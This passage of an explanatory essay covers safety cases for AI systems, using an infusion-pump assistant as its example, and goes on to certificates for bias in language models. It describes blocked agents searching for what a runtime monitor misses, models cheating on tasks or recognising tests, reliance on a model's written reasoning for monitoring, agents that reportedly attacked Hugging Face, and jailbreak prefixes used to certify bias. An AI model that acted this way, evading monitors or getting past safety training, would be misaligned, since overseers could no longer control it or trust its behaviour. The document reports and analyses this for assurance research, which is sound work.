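| The pump delivers the rate in the command | Proof that a small motor controller stays within 5% of that rate at any tube pressure in a stated range | The motor and tube behave as modelled |
| The other assumptions hold on the ward | Operating record: 18,000 commands in six months, with no known overdose | Staff notice and report overdoses |

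The enforcement experiment is weaker evidence than its 10,000 commands suggest. The model proposes a 50 about 12% of the time, so the blocking program had only about 1,200 chances to fail. By the zero-failure rule, its miss rate could still be as high as 0.25%. With twelve proposed 50s a day, that rate would let one through roughly every 33 days. The sub-claim therefore needs a further argument. An engineer can provide one by checking every transition in the program, which is an automaton with two states.

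The table also shows that evidence about the blocking program matters most. If the program works, the 12% figure affects only how often it has to intervene, but if it fails, the patient's safety depends on the model.

Confidence in a whole safety case is hard to calculate from confidence in its parts. If each of five sub-claims had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 25%. But a hospital has no comparable figure for the chance that the reviewers missed something, and there is little evidence that any method of calculating overall confidence gives trustworthy results.

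### Hazards, detectors and inputs

The rule against a 50 does not cover every overdose. Ten "bolus 5" commands within an hour deliver as much as one "bolus 50", and each of them is permitted. Dantas and colleagues found this limitation across the research on AI agents, where the guarantees from runtime monitors cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. For the pump, a second rule could limit the total dose per hour. That rule is easy to write once someone has thought of the hazard, but none of the methods in the lower four rows would have found the hazard, because they all start from the rules that the reviewers wrote down.

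Next, suppose the pharmacy starts supplying the drug at ten times the old concentration. "Set 5" now delivers what "set 50" used to. The detector still identifies every 50 correctly, and the search, the sample and the proof remain valid, but the ward is now dangerous. A good safety case would list the concentration as an assumption and make someone responsible for checking it when the supply changes.

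The 14% limit also depends on where the 1,000 records came from. If the ward begins to take patients with kidney failure, the sample may contain few records like theirs. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* noted that each new patient might differ from the data used to train a clinical model, so the system has to judge for each patient whether the model applies. An operating record can reveal such a mismatch, but often only after it has affected some patients. The range of weights in the top claim prevents one version of the problem, provided the software does not run outside that range.

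### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures, those that would normally destroy an aircraft and kill many people on board, to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, showing this through testing at 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free flight hours, or about 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

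Butler and Finelli made the classic version of this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered a popular workaround, running several independently written programs and taking a vote. If three programs each failed once in 1,000 hours and never failed together except by chance, the combination would be far more reliable than any of them. But someone would have to show that the failures were independent, and Butler and Finelli concluded that this would take as much testing as the original problem.

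Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a tester begins with no view about the failure rate $\lambda$, treating all values as equally plausible, and then sees $T$ hours without a failure. The probability that the system survives another $s$ hours is:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\,T e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda=\frac{T}{T+s}$$

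When $s=T$, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has even odds of surviving the next 10,000. A tester who starts with a favourable view of the system can reach higher confidence, but most of that confidence then comes from the initial view rather than from the test.

The table compares some targets with the figures that earlier sections reached. To convert miles into hours, it assumes an average speed of 20 miles per hour:

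| Target or result | Rate |
|---|---|
| Aviation target for catastrophic failure | $10^{-9}$ per hour |
| Strictest target for random hardware failures in ISO 26262, the main automotive safety standard | $10^{-8}$ per hour |
| Human drivers, at one fatal crash per 100 million miles | $2\times10^{-7}$ per hour |
| Waymo's fatal crashes, if there were none in 220 million miles | at most $2.7\times10^{-7}$ per hour |
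| A model with no failures in 100,000 sampled outputs | at most $3\times10^{-5}$ per output |
| BEAVER on the code task, with average pruning and unlimited search | at best 0.081 per reply |

A pump that receives 100 commands a day gets about four an hour, so 100,000 clean outputs would limit its failure rate to roughly one per 8,000 hours. That is more than 100,000 times the aviation limit. The comparison is harsh, because one overdose is less catastrophic than a plane crash. Society also accepts very different risks in different activities. On the assumptions used here, human drivers have a fatal crash about 200 times as often as aviation permits a catastrophic failure.

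A hospital might accept one released overdose command per ward per century. At 100 commands a day, that is one in 3.65 million, and supporting that rate by testing would take about 11 million commands with no overdoses released. A server generating 1,000 short commands a second could produce them in about three hours. Finding enough realistic patient records is much harder, since the ward would take 300 years to supply 11 million. Running 1,000 records 11,000 times each would give precise results for those records but little evidence about new patients. If a thousand wards used the assistant, a rate of one per ward per century would mean ten overdoses a year.

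DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, sets rules for how developers work rather than requiring them to measure a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. For example, developers must trace code to written requirements, and tests of the most critical software must exercise every condition that affects a decision. These rules are hard to apply to a neural network because nobody can trace one of its weights to a requirement.

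### Giving the critical claim to a monitor

One reply to the testing argument is that the generative model does not need to meet the target. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a design in which a complex controller runs the system and a monitor switches to a simple, well-understood controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, which may be small enough for a proof.

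For the pump, the probability of releasing a 50 is:

$$P(\text{release})=P(\text{model proposes a 50})\times P(\text{monitor misses it}\mid\text{model proposes it})$$

If retraining reduced the model's forbidden proposals to one in 1,000 commands, the monitor could miss one in 3,650 of them and still meet the target of one release per century. About 3,000 commands with no forbidden proposals would support the model's figure, and about 11,000 forbidden commands with no misses would support the monitor's, with a combined confidence of at least 90%. Together, the two tests would take about 14,000 trials instead of 11 million.

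The saving depends on the condition in the second factor, that the 11,000 forbidden commands resemble the ones the model really produces. If engineers write them by hand, the monitor could catch them all and still miss the model's own mistakes, which might use a format no engineer thought of. A model that makes one mistake in every thousand commands would have to generate 11 million commands to produce 11,000 real mistakes, so the original problem returns.

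Littlewood and Rushby avoid this condition for monitors simple enough to be perfect. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), they ask how likely it is that the monitor contains any flaw at all. A perfect monitor misses nothing. For a flawed one, they make the worst assumption, that it misses every mistake:

$$P(\text{release})\le P(\text{model proposes a 50})\times P(\text{monitor is flawed})$$

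The assessor's doubts about the model and the monitor must be independent, though the individual failures need not be. For the pump, a 5% chance that the monitor is flawed reduces the model's figure of one in 1,000 to one in 20,000. Meeting the target of one in 3.65 million would require the chance of a flawed monitor to be about 0.03%. That is a bold claim even for a ten-line program if "flawed" includes a wrong rule, a wrong reading of the command or an old drug concentration. The result is also an average over the assessor's beliefs. If the monitor is flawed, every ward with the same version has the same flaw.

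### When the monitor and the model fail together

A monitor is independent of a model only with respect to particular causes of failure. If the pump's model and monitor both read the patient's weight from the hospital's records, a wrong entry can lead the model to propose an overdose and the monitor to approve it. If the monitor used a scale in the bed instead, the two would no longer share this cause of failure. Waymo's validation layer and trajectory generator may likewise share a cause of failure.

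Separate teams can make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. Programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two language models trained on much of the same text seem at least as likely to make the same mistakes, so using one to monitor the other gives less protection than their separate error rates suggest.

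An AI agent can create another kind of dependence by responding to the monitor. When a blocked agent tries other routes, as in the study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, it is in effect searching for whatever the monitor misses, even if it does not intend to deceive. A monitor that measures physical quantities is harder to get around. The pump's limit on the total dose per hour would hold however the model worded its commands, provided that the limit was checked against the measured amount of drug leaving the pump.

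A simple monitor is possible only if a few trusted measurements, such as dose, distance or speed, reveal the danger. No such measurements show whether a reply gives sound medical advice, so the monitor would itself have to be a large model. Its safety case would be as difficult to make as the one the monitor was meant to replace.

### When no safe fallback exists

The monitor also needs a safe fallback to switch to. A laboratory robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a fallback that can fly and land it. Engineers distinguish *fail-safe* systems, which can shut down, from *fail-operational* ones, which have to keep working after a fault.

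Whether the pump can safely stop depends on the drug. Withholding a painkiller for ten minutes is unpleasant, but withholding a drug that maintains blood pressure is not safe. For that drug, the fallback might be to continue at the last rate a nurse approved and sound an alarm. This is safe only while the old rate remains suitable, so the case has to include how quickly the patient can deteriorate and how quickly the nurse arrives. The two minutes in the top claim then become one of the case's most important assumptions.

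Frequent interventions can undermine that assumption. Each of the toy model's twelve forbidden commands a day would set off an alarm. Nurses who find that most alarms need no action may start to respond more slowly, so the hospital would need to measure response times after months of use as well as in the first week. Although the critical claim depends on the monitor, a better model would still help by issuing fewer forbidden commands and so causing fewer alarms.

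If the monitor cannot recognise the danger, or no fallback is safe, the critical claim depends on the generative model itself. Current methods cannot show that such a model has a failure rate near one in a billion. The hospital can then only narrow the use, for instance by letting the assistant suggest a dose that a nurse must enter by hand. This works only if the nurse checks the dose before entering it.

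### What the rules accept in late 2026

Safety cases are already compulsory in some industries. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, points out that the European rail standard EN 50129 and ISO 26262 require them, and that certifiers increasingly ask for them for medical devices. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has recommended since 2014 that manufacturers submit one with a new infusion pump.

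Rules written for machine learning are newer and less settled. Participants at the *Science of Safe AI* workshop listed six efforts, two of which concern aerospace: a roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration and a taxonomy from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. The roadmap is a work plan and the taxonomy is a vocabulary, so neither specifies what evidence a manufacturer needs. The 2024 roadmap separates systems that finish learning before they fly from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with lower-risk uses.

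The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has gone into more detail in its 2024 guidance on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. Developers provide "learning assurance" by justifying the data, the training process and the conditions in which the model will operate, instead of tracing code to requirements. The agency opened a consultation on formal specifications in November 2025. Neither regulator appears to offer a way to certify a language model for a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

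ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends existing car safety standards to AI components and calls for an assurance argument for each. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can later turn into a full standard. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centers on the safety case and lists many hazards and mistakes that the case must address, but it sets no minimum level of safety for the vehicle. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in safety functions across industries. It is a technical report and imposes no requirements.

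The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), gives the most explicit instructions for building the argument. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements that the wider system places on it.
2. Turn these into requirements that a machine-learning model can meet, such as an error rate under stated conditions.
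3. Justify the data.
4. Justify the training process.
5. Verify the model with data or methods that its developers did not use during training.
6. Integrate the model into the system and check that the assumptions hold there.

Each stage produces documents and a piece of the safety case. York designed AMLAS for models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. A hospital that builds its pump assistant on another company's language model would struggle at the third stage, because it probably cannot inspect that model's training text. The hospital could justify its own fine-tuning data but would have to rely more heavily on the monitor.

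The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep logs and technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The Act specifies no failure rate and does not explicitly require a safety case, although a provider could use one to organise the required documents. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval, which would probably include the pump. Cars and aircraft remain mainly under their own sectors' laws.

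### Safety cases for training runs

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have begun to borrow safety cases from other industries. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed them for both company policy and government regulation. Most early work concerned whether to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues object that this omits the development decisions that other industries rely on. They add that the main reason to adopt safety cases is their record in those industries, and that this reason no longer holds if developers adopt the name without the practices.

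OpenAI has since applied the idea to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

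The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes guidelines under which developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks and should track whether models recognise that they are in a test. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, using partly trained versions of the same model. A live monitor should be able to alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Agents' transcripts should be stored where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

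Unlike stopping the pump, pausing a training run harms no patient, so the fallback is sound if the monitor acts before the model does damage outside the sandbox. The monitor's independence is more doubtful, because it gets some of its evidence from the model it is checking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that effective monitoring depends partly on the model's written reasoning, and that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. The September guidelines try to protect this evidence by hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards, so that training does not teach the model to make its reasoning look good.

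In that later statement, dated 18 November, OpenAI reports that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external use. This answers part of the objection from Feakins and colleagues. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access and has stopped relying on sandboxes alone, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. These layers reduce risk only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. The reviews remain within OpenAI's own structure. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

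In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure that the September proposal would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would put the industry far ahead of current practice. Both judgements seem fair, though an outsider could test the second only by reading a completed case, including the evidence against it.

### The dispute over confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who wrote it assumed that a type that had flown for decades was safe, and they missed the fire hazard. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* recounts that the accident report identified the use of safety cases as a major contributor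 and described a "culture of paper safety".

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, which makes clear that it is one-sided. She claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, identifies this as the bold statement that drew attention to her paper. Higher accident rates are weak evidence about the effect of safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any system of regulation, and Britain introduced safety cases there after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

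Leveson's argument about bias is stronger. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that a prescribed process avoids this bias because a company follows it and does not choose what to tell the regulator. In the same thread, Andrew Rae summarised her related concern that a persuasive case draws the regulator into the company's way of thinking. Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias is so serious, it does not badly affect the engineers whom the US aviation authority authorises to approve designs, many of whom work for the manufacturers.

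The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 suggest that it sometimes does. Investigators criticised both the assumptions about how pilots would respond to a new flight-control function and the authority's reliance on Boeing's own staff. But the aircraft had gone through a largely prescribed process, so the crashes also count against Leveson's remedy. People following fixed steps must still judge how severe a failure would be and how quickly a pilot will react.

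Supporters of safety cases concede some of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the objection that companies write them only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs goes further, citing research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case untainted by that bias. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases for frontier AI damage people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper case consists largely of evidence about risk gathered throughout development. That describes good practice, but the Nimrod case shows that a bad safety case can look much the same from outside.

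One proposed remedy is a *risk case*, a second document that argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But by their own account, the original idea was to replace the safety case with a risk case, so the rejection is little evidence against using both. For the pump, the hospital could give a separate team the model, the monitor and a month to find an overdose that the rules permit. That team would need access to everything the safety case team had, and would have to send its report directly to the people who approve the pump.

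## What certificates can show about bias

The UCLA–Illinois project also aims to prevent bias and discrimination. But "bias" can mean several different problems, most of which cannot be detected from any single output.

### Three problems with one name

Suppose a lender uses a language model to read loan applications and write letters approving or declining them. The model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, and no letter contains an unkind word about anyone.

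*Stereotyping output* is text that expresses a stereotype, such as a letter claiming that people from group B cannot handle money. A detector can check each letter separately, so the methods that work for the pump's rule also work here, and the lender's model would pass any such test.

*Counterfactual bias* is a difference between the answers to prompts that differ only in the group they name. To look for it, the lender has to submit the same application twice, once naming each group, and compare the letters.

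*Unequal rates* are differences in how often each group gets a given result over many outputs, such as the lender's 60% and 40%. Comparing these rates is a poor test for counterfactual bias. If the model uses only income and group B has lower incomes, the rates can be 60% and 40% even though changing the group in an application would not change the result. A model could also favour group A among low earners and group B among high earners, yet have equal rates overall.

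Random sampling makes counterfactual bias hard to detect from one pair of letters. Suppose the model approves a borderline application with probability 0.6 when it names group A and 0.4 when it names group B. The two letters then disagree 52% of the time ($0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4$). If a model approves both versions with probability 0.5, the letters disagree 50% of the time. To tell these models apart, the lender has to compare approval rates over repeated letters. With 100 letters for each version, a measured gap of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

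### Fairness definitions that conflict

Researchers also disagree about which rates ought to be equal. Let $A$ be the applicant's group, $D=1$ an approval and $Y=1$ an applicant who would repay. The main definitions each require one quantity to be the same for every group:

| Definition | What must be equal | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | $P(D=1\mid A)$ |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among people who would repay | $P(D=1\mid Y=1,A)$ |
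| Equalised odds | The same, and also the approval rate among people who would not | $P(D=1\mid Y,A)$ |
| Predictive parity | Repayment rate among approved applicants | $P(Y=1\mid D=1,A)$ |

The lender's figures can satisfy some of these and break others. Suppose each group has 400 applicants, and that far more of group A would repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 300 | 100 |
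| Approved, among those who would repay | 210 (70%) | 70 (70%) |
| Approved, among those who would not | 30 (30%) | 90 (30%) |
| Approved overall | 240 (60%) | 160 (40%) |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 87.5% | 43.75% |

The lender meets equalised odds exactly, but it fails demographic parity and predictive parity. Better engineering would not necessarily remove the conflict. Let $p$ be the share of a group who would repay, $t$ the approval rate among them and $f$ the approval rate among the others. The group's overall approval rate is:

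$$p\,t+(1-p)f=f+p\,(t-f)$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups but $p$ differs, the overall rates can match only when $t=f$, which means that the lender approves good and bad risks equally often. Predictive parity depends on the ratio of repayers to defaulters among approved applicants:

$$\frac{p\,t}{(1-p)\,f}$$

This ratio also changes with $p$, unless the lender never approves anyone who would default. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates in this way. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for risk scores.

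A certificate of fairness therefore means little unless it specifies a definition of fairness. Choosing that definition is partly a moral and legal decision, which the data do not settle. For example, if group B's repayment record is worse because lenders used to charge it higher interest, a lender that meets equalised odds may perpetuate that injustice.

### Agreement with stereotypes

BEAVER, the tree search that computes guaranteed bounds, applies most directly to stereotyping output. Wadhwa and colleagues ran it on 320 prompts covering 24 demographic groups and 16 topics, such as crime and leadership. Each prompt contained a stereotypical statement and asked the model to end its reply with "I agree" or "I disagree". A system prompt told the model that it hated the group. The detector flagged any agreement, including indirect agreement such as "That's true".

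The table gives the share of prompts that BEAVER certified as risky, meaning that it proved a probability of agreement above 10%, for ten of the twelve models:

| Model | Prompts certified risky | Average forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 82.2% | 98.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.9% | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.1% | 69.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 24.1% | 99.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2% | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 99.0 |
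| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 47.5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.0% | 99.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-4B | 0.0% | 99.0 |

As on the toxicity task, Phi-4's zero does not prove that it is safe, because the search ran out of passes on almost every prompt. On a given prompt, BEAVER might have found permitted replies with a total probability of 0.3 and agreements totaling 0.03, leaving 0.67 unresolved. That prompt would not count as risky, although the true probability of agreement could be as high as 0.7. This result could easily come from a model that refuses in many different wordings or from one that often agrees in many different wordings.

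A weak verifier can fail to certify any prompts as risky even when some are. For Gemma-3-12B, a sampling verifier with ten times BEAVER's budget certified none of the prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 12.2%.

Qwen3-4B's zero is much stronger evidence. Its average of 47.5 passes means the search stopped early on more than half of the prompts. On each of those, the upper bound was at least 0.9 and the lower bound at most 0.01 below it, so the model avoided agreement with probability at least 0.89. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 models' low scores to better alignment training than the previous generation had. Qwen2.5-14B's score fits that explanation, but Qwen2.5-7B also scored close to zero, after the search used up its budget.

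Because the system prompt was hostile, these figures are limited evidence about ordinary use. Mistral-Nemo's 82% may largely measure how readily it plays an assigned role. An employer or lender would have no reason to write such a prompt, although a malicious user might.

### Gendered words after one phrase

LLMCHECKER, which builds a cut-down tree of likely continuations and passes it to a model checker, can test for word associations. Gross and colleagues gave several models the phrase "The player won because" and computed the probability that the text would lean towards male or female terms within five tokens. The probabilities for male and female terms were 0.0365 and 0.0030 for Mistral-7B, 0.0224 and 0.0011 for Genstruct-7B, and 0.0020 and 0.0001 for Gemma-2B. Gross and colleagues conclude that these models and Llama 2 are biased towards men.

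The tree can leave out two thirds of the probability at these settings, so Mistral's true probability could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.71 for male terms and from 0.003 to 0.68 for female terms. The twelvefold difference describes the continuations in the tree and does not prove which gender is more common overall. Gemma-7B and BERT scored zero for both genders only because they produced no useful text.

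Changing one word in the opening also affected the result. In a separate test over three tokens, Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with four rough synonyms. "Athlete" and "champ" led to male terms much more often than "contestant" and "jock". A certificate for one opening phrase therefore provides little evidence about another.

Even exact figures would need a standard of comparison. The phrase "because he trained harder" does not treat anyone badly, and someone still has to decide whether male and female winners should be equally common in the text or appear in the same proportions as players in some real sport. The lender's letters would score zero for both genders because they address the applicant as "you".

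### Certifying pairs of prompts

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, test counterfactual bias directly with LLMCert-B, a tool that uses sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. They exclude questions whose answers should depend on the group, such as how to prepare for becoming a parent.

The tool puts the same random prefix in front of every prompt in a set, collects one reply to each and passes all the replies to a detector $\mathcal D$, which returns 0 if it finds no bias. For a model $L$, a set of prompts $P_1,\dots,P_s$ and a distribution of prefixes $\Delta$, the certificate bounds:

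$$P_{\text{prefix}\sim\Delta}\Big[\mathcal D\big(L(\text{prefix}+P_1),\dots,L(\text{prefix}+P_s)\big)=0\Big]$$

Chaudhary and colleagues drew 50 prefixes for each set and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. This takes a minute or two and does not require access to the model's internals. They used three kinds of prefix:

- Random tokens.
- Mixtures of *jailbreaks*, texts that people have written to get around a model's safety training. The program combines instructions from several jailbreaks and changes a few tokens at random.
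- Jailbreaks with random noise added to their embeddings, which works only on open models.

They took 250 unfinished sentences about professions for gender and 48 stereotypes for race. The table gives the unbiased share without a prefix and the average bounds with mixed jailbreaks:

| Model | Gender, no prefix | Gender, jailbreaks | Race, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
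| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.44 to 0.67 | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.60 to 0.83 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.93 to 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.92 to 1.0 | 0.93 to 1.0 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The GPT-4 results are still a good argument for the method, because they show a weakness that a fixed test set would have missed. With the main jailbreak in its original form, GPT-4 was unbiased 99.9% of the time on the gender prompts. Only the random variations lowered the bounds to between 0.80 and 0.96.

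The best possible certificate from 50 samples is an interval from 0.93 to 1.0, the Clopper–Pearson interval when the detector flags nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results are close to this limit but are still consistent with bias in about 7% of cases. Each interval applies to only one set of prompts, and at 95% confidence about twelve of the 250 gender intervals could miss the true value. The averages in the table summarise many certificates but are not certificates themselves.

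The detector is a bigger weakness. For the gender prompts, it compares how positive the replies are about each group, and its results matched human judgement in 76% of cases. If its results also differed from human judgement in 24% of cases on GPT-4's replies, the share that people would call unbiased could differ from the detector's figure by up to 24 percentage points. The bounds of 0.80 and 0.96 would then widen to 0.56 and 1.0.

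A flag also does not show which group was treated worse. In one example about automation, responses from Mistral and Gemini disparaged women while GPT-4's disparaged men, and all three were counted as biased. Refusals count as unbiased, so a model can score well by declining to answer. Chaudhary and colleagues report that several of the best results came from models that mostly did so.

Changing the group named in a prompt is a narrower test than counterfactual fairness, the idea that inspired it. Kusner and colleagues define a decision as counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same decision as a member of another group, including any differences that membership would have made to, say, their schooling or income. Replacing one word in the prompt leaves the schooling and income in the application unchanged.

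### Proofs for small classifiers

Sampling can miss a wording that changes the decision. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) try to prove that no such wording exists, using small transformers that classify text instead of writing it. In their gender experiment, the classifier reads a description of a person, based on 1994 US census records, and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year.

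Before training the classifier, Chen and colleagues train its word embeddings so that gendered words, such as "man" and "woman", lie very close together. They then freeze the embeddings. A verifier puts a box around the embedding of every word in a sentence and over-approximates the classifier's possible outputs for all points in the boxes. A binary search finds $\varepsilon_{\max}$, the largest box radius for which the verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same. If $\delta$ is the largest distance between the gendered words, the sentence gets a certificate when:

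$$\delta\le\varepsilon_{\max}$$

Here $\delta$ was 0.0003, measured among the fifty nearest neighbours of "male" and "female". Both classifiers were 88% accurate, but the one with eight transformer blocks received certificates for 100% of the sentences and the one with ten blocks for 20%. The published plots cover twenty sentences for each classifier.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the ten-block classifier is less fair, but their result does not establish this. Over-approximations get looser with depth, so the verifier may have failed to prove something true. Direct substitution could help settle the question. If a sentence contains two gendered words with fifty alternatives each, testing every combination takes only 2,500 runs of the classifier, and any changed prediction would be a real counterexample.

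The eight-block result is a proof about substitution, but the embeddings make it easier to obtain because they place "man" and "woman" so close together that the classifier can hardly tell them apart. The classifier can still use occupation, working hours and marital status, all of which differ between men and women in the census data. About 31% of the men in the full dataset earned more than $50,000, compared with 11% of the women. A classifier can therefore have a certificate for every sentence and still predict high pay for men far more often. A classifier that gave everybody the same answer would also be certified on every sentence, so the accuracy figure matters as much as the certified rate.

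The same paper applies the method to a detector of toxic comments, with a certified rate of 75%. The experiment shows a danger of word lists. The embeddings group together words from a public list of offensive terms, including "gay", and the distance between "gay" and a common swear word is within the radius that the certificate has to cover. If the detector is certified to block a sentence that contains the swear word, it provably also blocks the sentence with "gay" in its place. A certificate that a moderation system treats words alike can therefore guarantee that it censors people for naming their own group.

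### Comparing many outputs with a target

None of these certificates covers unequal rates. *Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI* (Buda, Primiero and colleagues, 2026) proposes a logic for such rates, called CTLF. A user states the intended distribution of a protected attribute, such as half men and half women, and the logic compares a series of outputs with it. The formula $\Box_{1/2}M$, for example, means that at least half of the outputs so far show a man.

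Buda and colleagues use the example of an image generator that receives the prompt "Give me a picture of an engineer" six times. If each picture shows either a man or a woman, there are $2^6=64$ possible series, and twenty of them contain three of each. Suppose the first four pictures show a man, two women and a man. Two of the four possible continuations result in three men and three women, so Buda and colleagues give the probability of a fair result as one half.

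This answer is correct only if the generator is equally likely to draw men and women, because the logic counts possible series without weighting them by how likely the model is to produce them. The paper starts from a training set that is 75% male and assumes that the generator reproduces this share. The probability of one man and one woman in the next two pictures would then be $2\times0.75\times0.25=0.375$. A search like BEAVER's could in principle supply such probabilities for a language model.

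The definition is also stricter than it looks because it requires an exact match. A generator equally likely to show a man or a woman in each picture would produce three men and three women in only 20 of 64 cases, or 31%. With a hundred pictures, it would produce exactly fifty of each about 8% of the time. A practical test would need a tolerance, and the user would still have to decide whether the gender split among pictured engineers should match the population, the profession or neither. Buda and colleagues illustrate the logic only on toy examples and do not test a real model.

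### From short outputs to decisions about people

Chaudhary and colleagues separate *representational harms*, such as stereotyping and denigration, from *allocation harms*, where a group loses money or opportunities. They note that anti-discrimination laws regulate allocation harms, but their detectors test for representational harms, as do BEAVER's classifier and LLMCHECKER's word counts. Using any of them as evidence about loans or jobs requires assuming that a model that generates text without stereotyping or denigrating a group will also produce fair decisions about its members.

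Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found good reason to doubt this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave language models texts in African American English and in Standardized American English and asked about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, even though the models' open statements about African Americans were much more positive. The texts did not mention race, so a test that changes only the name of a group would have had nothing to change.

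Whether a model agrees with stereotypes on a test may not predict what it writes freely. *QuantiBias* (2026) measures stereotypes in models' replies to open-ended requests before and after compression, which stores the models' weights less precisely. It documents cases where this bias rose after compression while refusal rates and multiple-choice bias scores stayed flat. A certificate for the full model therefore may not hold for the compressed version that a company runs to save money.

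Output length is less of an obstacle for decisions than for free text. If every letter from the lender's model opens with "approved" or "declined", a few forward passes give the exact probability of approval for one application. Repeating those passes with the other group's name gives the counterfactual gap without sampling error. This method doesn't work if the model reasons at length before deciding, and it covers only one application at a time.

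Demographic parity is the easiest definition to check, and checking it requires no access to the model. From the decisions on 1,000 applicants in each group, the lender could estimate the gap between approval rates of 60% and 40% to within about four percentage points. Equalised odds is much harder to check, because the lender doesn't learn whether the people it declined would have repaid unless it lends to a random sample of them and waits for the loans to run their course.

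## Enforcing fairness across outputs

A program can control the gap between the lender's approval rates only if it records earlier outputs and uses them when deciding the next one. The alternative is to train a different model.

### One sequence for all users

In *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*, Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024) treat all the images a generator produces, for all its users, as one endless sequence. Fairness is then a rule about how often each group appears in the sequence, which temporal logic can express. They call it *conditional* fairness because each rule applies to one subject, such as business leaders or poor people. A generator might show women often as business leaders and rarely as poor people, and a single frequency calculated over all images would hide this difference.

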